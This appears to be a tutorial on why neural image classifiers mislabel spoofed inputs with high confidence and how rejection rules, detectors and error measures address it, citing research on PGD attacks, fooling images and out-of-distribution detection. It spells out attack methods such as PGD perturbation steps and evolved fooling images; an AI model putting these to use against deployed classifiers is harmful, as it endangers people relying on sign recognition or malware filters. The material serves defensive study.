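# Training classifiers to reject spoofed inputs instead of mislabelling them

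## Why classifiers give spoofed inputs confident wrong labels

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. An image classifier might sort photographs into cats, trucks and airplanes; others match a face to a person or separate spam from ordinary mail. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which pass the input through layers of simple arithmetic units. Developers train a network on examples with known labels, adjusting its internal numbers (the weights) until its labels mostly match the known ones.

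A standard classifier gives every input one of its labels. A *spoofed input* is one that someone has made or altered so that the classifier gives it a label it should not have. The obvious protection is *rejection*, in which the classifier declines to give a label, either because a score falls below a threshold or because it assigns the input to an extra class for things that deserve no label. Spoofed inputs often receive confidence close to 100%, so a threshold on the classifier's own confidence, the most convenient score, often fails to reject them.

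### Logits, softmax and confidence

A network with K classes ends in K numbers, one for each class, called *logits*. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and a higher one counts in favour of its class. The *softmax* function turns the logits f₁, …, f_K into probabilities:

p_k = e^(f_k) / (e^(f₁) + e^(f₂) + … + e^(f_K))

Every p_k is positive, and the probabilities add up to one because the denominator is the sum of all the numerators. *Confidence* is the largest p_k.

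Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 100 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they cannot show that the evidence for every class is weak. Softmax also reserves no probability for "none of these". For example, CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. If a CIFAR-10 classifier receives a picture of a mushroom, its ten probabilities still sum to one. The least misleading output would be a tenth for each class, but ordinary training never teaches the classifier to produce it, because every training example has exactly one right answer and training pushes that answer's probability towards one.

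### Kinds of spoofed input

An *altered genuine input* is a real example of a known class that an attacker has changed slightly so that the classifier gives it another class's label. For example, a classifier may label an altered photograph of a lion as a library. In the research literature, "adversarial example" usually means this kind of input. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported the effect in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They found that a change people can hardly perceive can flip the label, and that the same change can flip the label in a second network trained on different examples.

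A *fooling input* belongs to no known class. The attacker builds it from scratch. It might look like television static, yet the classifier labels it "lion" with near certainty.

An *altered outlier* is a real input from outside the known classes that an attacker has changed slightly so that the classifier accepts it as one of them. *DARTS* (2018), a study of attacks on traffic-sign recognition, describes adding a faint perturbation to an advertisement, a drawing or graffiti so that the classifier reports a road sign chosen by the attacker.

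All of these differ from an ordinary outlier, which nobody has tampered with, such as a handwritten digit that happens to reach the CIFAR-10 classifier. Researchers call genuine inputs *in-distribution*, meaning they come from the same source and set of classes as the training data, and call outliers *out-of-distribution*, or OOD. In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) compare the cases for CIFAR-10 classifiers.

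| Input | Labels the classifier gave | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine, unaltered | Each of the ten classes | 0.99 |
| Genuine, altered | Cat | 1.00 |
| Outlier, unaltered | Scattered: truck, horse, ship, frog and others | 0.53 |
| Outlier, altered | Cat | 1.00 |

Ordinary outliers, in the third row, also get wrong labels, but with visibly lower confidence. The size of the gap varies. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) measured mean confidence between 0.74 and 0.80 on four collections of ordinary outliers, against 0.95 on genuine CIFAR-10 test images. Even so, *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) reports that confidence alone scores from 75% to 99% at telling untampered outliers from genuine inputs, depending on the data and the network. Tampering removes the difference.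 When Hein and colleagues adjusted noise images to raise the classifier's confidence, the mean reached 1.000, above that of the genuine photographs.

### How an attacker finds a spoofed input

During training, calculus tells the developer how to nudge each weight so as to reduce the network's error. An attacker can use the same calculus with the roles exchanged, holding the weights fixed and nudging the pixels. The standard method is *projected gradient descent*, or PGD, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made common. Each step computes

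x_next = Π( x + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x) )

where the loss measures how badly the network does on the correct label, α is the step size, and the sign function keeps only the direction, up or down, for each pixel value. The symbol Π stands for the projection: if a step has carried any pixel value too far from the original, PGD pulls it back to the limit. To obtain one particular wrong label, the attacker steps downhill on the loss for that label instead.

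That limit is the *perturbation budget*, the largest change the attacker may make. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues allowed each pixel value to move by at most 8 on its scale of 0 to 255, which researchers write as 8/255. They trained against an attack that started at a random point within the budget and took seven steps of size 2. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses, so an attacker usually needs only one or two runs.

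In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained a standard, undefended CIFAR-10 network that labelled 94.1% of unaltered test images correctly. Under a 100-step PGD attack, its accuracy fell to 3.7% at a perturbation budget of 3/255 and to 0.7% at 8/255.

PGD works from any starting point. It turns a genuine photograph into an altered genuine input, a picture from outside the classes into an altered outlier, and random noise into a fooling input.

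### The discovery of fooling images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) wanted to see what images would emerge if a computer evolved pictures to get high-confidence labels from a classifier. They had hoped for recognisable images rather than deceptive ones. They tested LeNet, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes.

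Nguyen and colleagues bred the images with an evolutionary algorithm. It kept the best image so far for every class, picked one at random and mutated it. The mutant then replaced the stored image of any class for which the network gave it a higher probability. The researchers used two encodings, or ways of storing an image so that it can mutate. The direct encoding stored every pixel separately, starting from random noise. The indirect encoding stored a small network, called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), that computes a pixel's colour from its position. A single mutation to a CPPN can change the whole picture, which favours symmetry and repeated motifs. People had already used CPPNs to breed recognisable pictures by hand on a public website, so the encoding could in principle have produced a convincing starfish.

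Both encodings quickly fooled LeNet on MNIST. Within 50 generations, the direct encoding had produced static-like images that LeNet labelled as each of the digits with at least 99.99% confidence. AlexNet was harder to fool on ImageNet. After 20,000 generations of direct encoding, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was only 21.59%, although 45 classes had images at 99% or more. The CPPN encoding reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. AlexNet's median confidence on real photographs it labelled correctly was 86.7%, so confidence alone could not distinguish a typical CPPN image from a typical correctly labelled photograph.

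Nguyen and colleagues' third method used gradient ascent instead of evolution. They started from the average ImageNet picture plus a little noise and followed the gradient of one class's probability until that probability passed 99.99%. The resulting images were also mostly unrecognisable.

Many of the evolved images got the same label from networks that had played no part in making them. Two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same top label to 64.4% of the images evolved on one of them, compared with the 0.1% expected from guessing at random among 1,000 classes. Only 6.1% received at least 99% confidence from both. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, gave the same label to 20.7% of the images evolved on GoogLeNet. Averaging the outputs of three networks did not prevent fooling, because evolution still found images for 231 classes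 with at least 90% confidence. Retraining a network to recognise fooling images as a separate class had mixed results.

Random noise can also fool a classifier, without any breeding. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) fed 10,000 images of random noise to an MNIST network. It gave 98.35% of them some digit with a probability above one half, and its average confidence on those was 92.8%.

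### Why confidence grows far from the data

Nguyen and colleagues' leading hypothesis is that this happens because the networks are *discriminative* models, which learn the probability of a label given an input but not how likely the input itself is. Such a model divides the whole space of possible images among the classes. The space is enormous (for CIFAR-10 images it has 3,072 dimensions, one per pixel value), and real photographs fill very little of it, so each class's region is far larger than the part its examples occupy. A synthetic image can therefore lie in the "starfish" region, far from any boundary, and be labelled with high confidence without being close to any picture of a starfish.

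A *generative* model, which also learns how probable each input is, might avoid this by assigning the image a low probability. Nguyen and colleagues could not test the idea at ImageNet scale. Later evidence has been discouraging, as Hein and colleagues cite work in which generative models assigned high probability to inputs from outside their training distribution.

The territory picture explains why confidence can be high far from the data. Hein and colleagues proved that it must be high there for a very common kind of network, one built from ReLU units. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so each unit is either on, passing its value through, or off. While the same units stay on, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so its logits are linear functions of the input, plus a constant. A large enough change to the input switches some units and gives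 a different linear function. The input space therefore splits into a finite number of flat-sided regions, with one linear function in each.

Multiplying every pixel value of an image x by a growing factor t moves the input along a straight line away from the origin, the all-zero image. Because the regions are convex, the line cannot re-enter a region it has left. There are finitely many regions, so the line must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on, the logit for each class k has the form t·s_k + a_k, where the slope s_k and the offset a_k are constant. The logit with the largest slope eventually exceeds the others by a margin that grows linearly with t, so the softmax probability of its class tends to one.

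If two classes have logits 2t and t, the first class has probability e^(2t) / (e^(2t) + e^t), which simplifies to 1 / (1 + e^(−t)). This is 0.73 at t = 1, 0.993 at t = 5, and 0.99995 at t = 10. Increasing t makes the same image brighter without improving the evidence. Constant terms in the logits only delay the outcome. If the logits are 2t and t + 5, the first class reaches 0.99995 at t = 15.

The theorem requires that no two classes have identical slopes throughout a region, and Hein and colleagues consider a violation hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. It holds for almost every direction, except where classes tie exactly for the steepest slope. It covers convolutional and residual layers and the usual kinds of pooling, so it applied to most image classifiers of its time. Two popular fixes do not solve the problem. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant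 before softmax, slows the growth of the top class's lead but does not stop it. Rejecting low-confidence inputs does not help when the network assigns a spoofed input high confidence.

The theorem describes inputs scaled up without limit, so it does not strictly apply to images, whose pixel values have a maximum. The behaviour it describes still occurs in valid images. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until the network reached 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 1.5 for MNIST and 8.1 for CIFAR-10. When they forced the scaled noise back into the valid pixel range, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images, depending on the dataset, still received more than 95% confidence. Networks they trained to have low confidence on noise needed larger factors on most datasets, but also eventually reached 99.9%.

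A radial basis function (RBF) network behaves differently. It builds its logits from bell-shaped units that respond only near particular points, so far from the data all its logits fade to zero and every class gets equal probability. When Goodfellow and colleagues gave such a network their random noise, it made no confident errors. However, RBF networks generalise poorly, and the deep versions the team tried were hard to train. More recent work changes the ReLU network itself. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class and proves that it dominates the original ones far enough from the data. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) argues for layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard size. Stable logits can still produce high confidence, though. If the leading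 logit settles 10 above its only rival, confidence settles at 0.99995.

### Small changes to genuine inputs

None of this explains why a classifier labels an altered photograph of a lion as a library. An altered genuine input lies within 8/255 of a real photograph, which is very close to the data, so detectors built to flag outliers mostly accept it. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) altered CIFAR images by at most 1/255 to fool the classifier. The detectors it tested were set to pass 95% of genuine images, and they mostly passed the altered ones too.

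Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that spoofed inputs fool classifiers because many tiny changes add up. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. An attacker who shifts every pixel value by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the score by ε·m·n. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so with ε = 8/255 and, for illustration, weights of size 0.05, the score rises by about 4.8. If the score is the gap between two logits, a class that trailed by 2 now leads by almost 3. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out and would typically move the score by less than 0.1. This is why a network can label a grainy photograph correctly but mislabel one with much subtler changes computed by an attacker.

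The argument assumes that the network is linear around each image, but measurements contradict this. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computed exactly which linear pieces a network passes through along a line. The path from a genuine image to its altered version crossed significantly more pieces than a path in a random direction. The simple version of the linear explanation is therefore wrong, although small effects can still accumulate in a nonlinear function.

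Some of the weakness is there before training begins. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that in a two-class convolutional network with random weights, a single gradient step on the input flips the label with probability at least 0.95. For a typical input with d values, the step's length is on the order of the input's length divided by √d. For a CIFAR-sized image, that is about 2% of the image's length, times a constant that depends on the architecture. The proof covers only untrained networks with a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, but it suggests that flaws in the training data cannot be the only cause.

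### Why the wrong label can be plausible

An attacker who doesn't choose a class gets a haphazard one. Of the random noise images that fooled Goodfellow and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, 49.7% were labelled as frogs and none as airplanes. But a single gradient step towards a chosen class succeeded 75.3% of the time on average, and 24.7% of the time for airplanes, the hardest class. An attacker can therefore aim for a stop sign or a particular person's face, and the result will look like an ordinary output to whatever system acts on it.

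Nguyen and colleagues' evolved images also contain some features of the classes they are labelled as. The "baseball" has red stitching on white, the "starfish" has orange against blue water, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Images that LeNet classified as a 1 tend to contain vertical bars. Evolution only had to produce features that distinguish a class from the others, not a whole object. Removing some of the repeated motifs usually lowered the confidence slightly, which led Nguyen and colleagues to suspect that the networks rely more on local detail than on overall structure.

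For altered genuine inputs, the features are invisible to people, but *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) showed by experiment that they exist. The researchers altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that a standard network gave it a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with a picture of a dog labelled "cat", for example. A new network trained on this set got 63.3% of ordinary, correctly labelled photographs right, where guessing gives 10%. When the false labels instead followed a fixed rule, so that the visible content of every picture pointed consistently to the wrong answer, a new network still got 43.7% right. The alterations must therefore contain patterns that help to identify cats in ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues call these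 patterns *non-robust features* because they are useful for prediction but so faint that a small change can reverse them.

Crawford and colleagues agree only in part. They compared how an attack affects its target network with how it affects four others of the same design, trained from different random starting weights. If an alteration carries real features of the new class, the other networks should respond to it too. If it exploits a quirk of one network, which they call an adversarial bug, the others should hardly respond. They found both kinds, with bugs dominating when the limit on the size of alterations was small and real features dominating when it was larger. At a limit of 1/255, 64.3% of the successful alterations moved the other networks' output by less than a tenth of the usual distance between images of the two classes. At 8/255, only 0.2% did. At the larger limit, a second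 network of the same design would be a poor check on the first, because its output nearly always shifts too.

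## Deciding what to reject and how to count errors

A developer training a classifier to reject spoofed inputs must first decide whether it should reject every input that someone has tampered with or only inputs it would otherwise mislabel. For a standard network, the two goals are nearly the same, because it mislabels almost every altered input. They differ for a network that has learned to resist some attacks, because it labels some altered inputs correctly. The choice of goal then determines whether rejecting those inputs counts as an error.

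### Tampered inputs and mislabelled inputs

Fooling inputs and altered outliers have no correct label, so any label is wrong and both goals call for rejection. An altered genuine input still has a correct label. A photograph of a lion with every pixel value shifted by 8/255 still shows a lion, so labelling it "lion" is not an error. Classifiers often label such inputs correctly after *adversarial training*, which means training on inputs altered by an attack such as PGD. In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) note that adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks label more than half of altered inputs correctly. They conclude that a classifier should reject the inputs it would otherwise mislabel, whether or not anyone has altered them.

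Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, make the same case about outliers in general. They brightened CIFAR-10 test images by increasing factors, and a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. Nobody can say at which factor the images stop being in-distribution, but the true labels show which predictions are wrong. A detector that rejected every image at the first brightening step would discard about four correct predictions for each wrong one. Even a perfect outlier detector would accept every ordinary test image, including those the network mislabels. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) also concludes that outlier detection is at best a rough proxy for catching a model's errors.

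The proxy also fails in the other direction. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that training a network only on cars and trucks doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes either from a dog, so it may label a dog as a truck with high confidence.

Rejecting every tampered input makes sense when the tampering itself matters. A passport office, for example, has reason to stop an application with a doctored photograph even if the software matches the photograph to the right person. In most other uses, the goal is to prevent *accepted errors*, which are inputs that the classifier accepts and labels wrongly.

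### Chow's rule

The standard answer to when a classifier should reject dates from 1970 and is named after Chi-Keung Chow. Suppose a wrong label costs 1, a correct label costs nothing, and rejecting costs c. If the most likely class has probability p given the input, labelling the input has an expected cost of 1 − p. Chow's rule is to reject when that expected cost exceeds the cost of rejecting:

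reject if 1 − p > c

With c = 0.2, the classifier should give a label only when p is at least 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the classifier doesn't need to know p exactly, since 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. If a wrong label costs $500 and a manual check costs $5, then c is 0.01 and the classifier should give a label only when p is at least 0.99.

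Often nobody can measure the harm of an error and the harm of a rejection in the same units. A developer can instead set a maximum error rate among accepted inputs and accept as many as possible, or set the share of inputs to accept and minimize the error rate among them. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that both formulations lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's, a threshold on the expected error. The strategies differ only in where the threshold lies and how they treat inputs that fall exactly on it.

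Chow's rule assumes that every input belongs to some known class. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, extended it to a mixture of genuine inputs and outliers. The optimal classifier rejects an input x if

r(x) + w · π/(1 − π) · p_out(x)/p_in(x) > c

r(x) is the chance that the label is wrong if x is genuine, and π is the share of outliers among all inputs. The weight w is the extra cost of labelling an outlier instead of rejecting it. The last ratio compares how common inputs like x are among outliers and among genuine inputs. Take c = 0.2, w = 1, π = 1% and r(x) = 0.05. If inputs like x are ten times as common among outliers as among genuine inputs, the left side is about 0.15 and the classifier should label x. If they are twenty times as common, the left side is about 0.25 and the classifier should reject x. A good rejection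 score therefore has to combine the risk of a wrong label with the evidence that the input is an outlier.

Both rules require the true probabilities, but a network supplies only estimates. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, states that Chow's rule is not appropriate when the confidence scores are inexact, and attacks make the scores far less accurate. A spoofed input with a confidence of 1.00 has an estimated error of zero, so Chow's rule accepts it however small the penalty for rejection. The extended rule also depends on p_out, which is not fixed and can't be estimated in advance when an attacker chooses inputs after studying the classifier.

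### Confidence and the probability of the true class

Pang and colleagues measured how much rejecting low-confidence inputs improves accuracy. They trained one CIFAR-10 network in the standard way and another adversarially, and attacked both with ten steps of PGD. They set a confidence threshold that rejects at most 5% of the inputs the network labels correctly, and measured accuracy on the inputs that remained. For comparison, they also thresholded on *true confidence*, the probability the network assigns to the correct class.

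| Network | Test images | Accuracy, no rejection | Accuracy, threshold on confidence | Accuracy, threshold on true confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Unaltered | 95.36% | 98.40% | 100% |
| Standard | Altered | 0.22% | 0.18% | 100% |
| Adversarially trained | Unaltered | 82.67% | 87.39% | 96.55% |
| Adversarially trained | Altered | 53.58% | 57.23% | 88.75% |

Thresholding confidence does not help the standard network against altered images. It gains the adversarially trained network less than four percentage points, whereas true confidence would gain it 35. True confidence can reach 100% on the standard network under attack, but only by rejecting nearly all the altered images, because the network labels just 0.22% of them correctly.

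A deployed classifier cannot use true confidence, the probability it assigns to the correct class, because computing it requires the correct label. True confidence is still useful as a training target because it can separate right labels from wrong ones exactly, provided the classifier first rejects every input whose top class has a probability of one half or less. When an accepted label is right, the true class is the top class, so true confidence is above one half. When the label is wrong, another class has a probability above one half, so true confidence is below one half.

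Pang and colleagues approximate true confidence by adding a small second output, A, to the network. A lies between 0 and 1, and multiplying it by the confidence gives the *rectified confidence*. During training, when the correct labels are available, they push this product towards true confidence. The ideal A is 1 when the network labels an input correctly. If the network gives a dog a probability of 0.90 of being a cat and 0.06 of being a dog, the ideal A is 0.06/0.90, or about 0.07.

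They proved that the separation still holds when A has some error. If A is within ξ/2 of its ideal value and the confidence exceeds 1/(2 − ξ), then rectified confidence is above one half for every right label and below one half for every wrong one. With ξ = 0.2, for example, A may be off by 0.1, and the confidence has to exceed about 0.56. The two metrics are coupled in that rectified confidence is used to separate right labels from wrong ones among the inputs that pass the confidence threshold.

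The theorem does not guarantee that A is accurate enough on a given input, and this can't be checked without the correct label. Pang and colleagues report that only some inputs meet the conditions, including around half of the altered ones in one experiment. In their main tests, they used rectified confidence alone as the rejection score. Against a 100-step PGD attack at 8/255, it raised accuracy on accepted inputs from 57.30% with plain confidence to 58.21%, a small gain compared with the 88.75% that true confidence reached in the ten-step test. An attacker who knows the rejection rule can also mount an adaptive attack that targets A directly.

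### Counting errors at one threshold

Accuracy on accepted inputs is one of several measures in use, and an example shows how they differ. Suppose a classifier receives 100,000 inputs, of which 1,000 are spoofed. The developer sets the threshold to accept 95% of the 99,000 genuine inputs and so rejects the other 4,950. At that threshold, one detector accepts 15% of the spoofed inputs and another accepts 90%. Suppose also that the classifier mislabels 4% of the accepted genuine inputs and every accepted spoofed input.

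| | Detector accepting 15% of spoofed inputs | Detector accepting 90% of spoofed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine inputs rejected | 4,950 | 4,950 |
| Spoofed inputs rejected | 850 | 100 |
| Spoofed inputs accepted | 150 | 900 |
| Coverage | 94.2% | 94.95% |
| Selective risk | 4.2% | 4.9% |

*Coverage* is the share of all inputs that the classifier accepts, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those. Neither is very informative alone. For example, a classifier that accepts a single input and labels it correctly has a selective risk of zero. An attack can be hard to notice even when both are reported. Here, six times as many spoofed inputs get through, but selective risk rises by less than one percentage point because ordinary mistakes outnumber them. Franc, Prusa and Paplham compute selective risk over accepted genuine inputs only. By that definition, both detectors have a selective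 risk of 4%, and accepted spoofed inputs count only towards a separate limit on how many outliers the classifier may accept.

The example also gives a price for rejection. The better detector turns away almost six genuine inputs for each spoofed one it stops, so it pays for itself only if an accepted spoofed input costs at least 5.8 times as much as a needless rejection. For the worse detector the figure is 49.5. (Both figures ignore the benefit of rejecting genuine inputs that the classifier would have mislabelled.)

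### Measures that ignore the label

Work on outlier detection mostly reports two other numbers. *FPR95* is the share of outliers accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of genuine inputs, so it is 15% and 90% for the detectors above. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) defines it this way. *MorphSNN* (2026) instead reports the share of genuine inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of outliers. The two can differ widely for the same detector, so readers have to check which one a paper uses.

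*AUROC* needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen genuine input scores higher than a randomly chosen outlier, with ties counting one half, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Because it averages over all thresholds, a detector with a good AUROC can still perform badly at the threshold a developer uses. AUROC also does not depend on how rare outliers are, and *What Information Matters?* (2026) cautions that it can look too optimistic when they are rare. The detector that rejects 850 spoofed inputs and 4,950 genuine ones would have the same AUROC if half of all inputs were spoofed.

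FPR95 and AUROC don't measure whether an accepted input gets the right label. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) describes the benchmark task as having two kinds of error, flagging a genuine input and missing an outlier. Accepting a photograph of a cat but labelling it a truck therefore counts as a success, because cats are a known class. When an adversarially trained network accepts an altered photograph and labels it correctly, the result still counts as a failure if the test set lists that photograph among the inputs to reject.

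The choice of which genuine inputs a detector should accept can reverse a comparison between detectors. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) compared plain confidence with GradNorm, a more elaborate detector. The FPR95 of plain confidence was 27.54% worse than GradNorm's when all genuine validation images counted as inputs to accept, but 16.55% better when only the correctly labelled ones did. The first method penalised plain confidence for giving low scores to images that the network mislabelled, even though a rejection score ought to be low for those images. *Unified Out Of Distribution Detection* (2023) describes one remedy, which is to set the 95% threshold on correctly labelled genuine inputs and count the mislabelled ones among those to reject.

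Franc and colleagues showed the same problem in an artificial task simple enough that they could compute the best possible scores. The ideal outlier detector had an AUROC of 0.88. When it had to accept 70% of genuine inputs and at most 20% of outliers, 15.7% of the genuine inputs it accepted were mislabelled. A score that combined outlier detection with the risk of a wrong label had the same AUROC but an error rate of 13.3%. The benefit of combining was much smaller on real images. With CIFAR-10 as the genuine data and the similar CIFAR-100 as outliers, adding a nearest-neighbour outlier score to confidence lowered the error rate from 0.676% to 0.652%.

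### Averaging accepted errors over all thresholds

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, wanted one number that does take labels into account. They start from the *generalized risk*, which is accepted errors divided by all inputs instead of by accepted inputs. In the example it is 3.9% for one detector and 4.7% for the other. Averaging it over every level of coverage, from accepting nothing to accepting everything, gives the area under the generalized risk coverage curve, or *AUGRC*. It lies between 0 and ½, and lower is better. For plain right-or-wrong errors,

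AUGRC = (1 − AUROC_f) · a · (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)²

where a is the classifier's accuracy without rejection and AUROC_f is the chance that a correctly labelled input scores higher than a mislabelled one. A classifier with 90% accuracy and an AUROC_f of 0.9 has an AUGRC of 0.014. With random scores it would have 0.05. Improving either the classifier or the score always improves the result.

The older and more common measure, AURC, averages selective risk and lacks that property. Selective risk divides by the number of accepted inputs, so a mistake among the few most confident predictions has a very large effect. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, AURC gave the better score to the method that was less accurate and ranked its errors less well. Switching to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 scoring methods on five of six datasets.

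The case against AURC is weaker for spoofed inputs. The confident mistakes that distorted the CIFAR-10 comparison were on ambiguous or wrongly labelled images, which are reasonable to discount. But attackers cause confident mistakes on purpose, so a developer may want those to count heavily. AUGRC also averages over thresholds that nobody would choose, and it reflects spoofed inputs only if the test set contains them. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) returns to selective risk at a chosen coverage and trains networks to lower it on altered inputs.

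### Rejecting small changes

Unlike these measures, *robust error* covers the worst case, in which the attacker tries every alteration within the perturbation budget. It is the share of test inputs for which some permitted alteration produces anything but the right label, so rejection counts as an error. *Robust error with rejection* is more lenient because rejecting an altered version does not count as an error. A test input counts as an error only if the classifier rejects or mislabels the unaltered version, or accepts some altered version with a wrong label.

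That leniency can be exploited, as Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) showed in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*. They tested CCAT, which trains a network to lose confidence as an input moves away from the training example. On MNIST digits, CCAT rejected only 1.82% of unaltered images, and its robust error with rejection was 24.5% for alterations of up to 0.4 of the brightness range. Yet for 99.3% of test images, they found a change of at most 0.02 of that range that made it reject the image. A little dirt on a camera lens could have a similar effect. An attacker who only wants to stop the system working would need hardly any effort, and a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign may need a human to intervene.

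Chen and colleagues therefore attach a cost to rejecting an altered input, which falls, or at least never rises, as the alteration grows. They call the setting *stratified rejection*. In the step version, rejection costs as much as a wrong label up to a chosen size of change and nothing beyond it. In the ramp version, rejecting a change of size r costs

(1 − r/ε)^t

where ε is the perturbation budget and t sets how quickly the cost falls. With ε = 8/255 and t = 2, rejecting an unaltered input costs 1, rejecting a change of 2/255 costs 0.56, and rejecting a change of 6/255 costs 0.06. The *total robust loss* assumes that the attacker picks the most damaging option for each test input, either an accepted error at a cost of 1 or the costliest rejection, and averages the results. When rejections of changes up to 0.02 count in full, CCAT's loss on MNIST rises from 0.245 to 0.994.

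Chen and colleagues' own method runs a small PGD attack on each input and rejects the input if the attack changes its label. In effect, it rejects inputs close to a boundary between classes. Suppose every genuine input lies at least ¾ε from the nearest boundary, and the classifier rejects everything within ¼ε of one. A change of up to ½ε cannot move a genuine input into the rejection zone, so the classifier still labels it correctly. A larger change, up to ε, may move it into the zone or even across the boundary, but not far enough to leave the zone on the other side, where it would be mislabelled.

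Results on real data were less favourable. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the method's best loss was 0.429, against 0.500 for the best competitor, when the only rejections that counted towards the loss were those of unaltered inputs. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, the method won under most of the cost functions. Under the ramp with t = 2, however, its loss was 0.130, against a competitor's 0.075, because that ramp still penalises rejecting inputs with larger changes, which the method tends to do. The measure also applies only to altered genuine inputs, because a fooling input has no genuine original from which to measure the change.

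### How the rejection rate changes the winner

Even after the measure is chosen, the best method can depend on how many inputs the user is willing to reject. In *Out-Of-Distribution Is Not Magic*, Meiri, Dubin and colleagues (2025) compared two detectors on internet traffic. ODIN rejects inputs whose adjusted confidence falls below a threshold, while GradBP measures how strongly an input would change the network if training continued. One task was to separate malicious traffic from benign, with unfamiliar malware among the outliers. The other was to identify eight kinds of benign application traffic, with unfamiliar applications as outliers. None of the outliers had been altered to fool the classifier.

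| Task | Share of inputs rejected | Accuracy on accepted inputs, ODIN | Accuracy on accepted inputs, GradBP | Outliers caught, ODIN | Outliers caught, GradBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious or benign | 10% | 79% | 79% | 31% | 30% |
| Malicious or benign | 30% | 87% | 93% | 66% | 82% |
| Malicious or benign | 50% | 87% | 99% | 75% | 98% |
| Eight applications | 10% | 79% | 78% | 21% | 20% |
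| Eight applications | 30% | 90% | 87% | 70% | 59% |
| Eight applications | 50% | 96% | 93% | 92% | 84% |

At a rejection rate of 10%, the detectors perform almost equally well on both tasks. At higher rates, GradBP does better on malware and ODIN does better on applications. The results at 10% are close partly because the rate limits how many outliers any detector can catch. The published rates imply that about a quarter of the inputs in the malware task were outliers, so a detector that rejects only 10% of inputs can catch at most 40% of the outliers. Raising the rate to 50% allows larger gains, but GradBP then also rejected a third of the genuine traffic in the malware task. If only one input in a hundred were an outlier, nearly everything rejected at that rate would be genuine.

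The labels given to the missed outliers also mattered. In the malware task, ODIN missed 661 outliers, and the classifier labelled 659 of them benign. GradBP, at a 30% rejection rate, missed 362, and the classifier labelled 193 of them benign. An operator trying to keep malware out would care a great deal about that difference, but it would not affect AUROC or FPR95.

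## Setting a confidence threshold on an existing classifier

The easiest way to add rejection is to leave the classifier unchanged, compute a confidence score from its outputs or internal values, and reject any input that scores too low. Researchers call such detectors *post-hoc* because developers can add them after training. They catch many ordinary outliers, but the commonly used detectors fail badly against an attacker who optimises the input to get a high score.

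### Four scores

In the versions given here, a higher score always means that the input looks more genuine. The simplest score is the *maximum softmax probability*, which is confidence under another name:

S(x) = max_k p_k

The *energy score* works on the logits directly:

S(x) = T · log( e^(f₁/T) + … + e^(f_K/T) )

T is a temperature, usually 1. Many papers put a minus sign in front, so that outliers get the higher values. Gursoy and Mansard (2026) point out in *TriScore* that energy keeps the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards. For example, logits of 10, 0 and 0 give the same softmax confidence as logits of 3, −7 and −7, about 0.9999, but their energy scores are about 10 and 3.

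*ODIN* nudges the input before scoring it. Write p_k(x; T) for the softmax probabilities after dividing every logit by T. Then

x̃ = x + η · sign(gradient of log max_k p_k(x; T) at x)

S(x) = max_k p_k(x̃; T)

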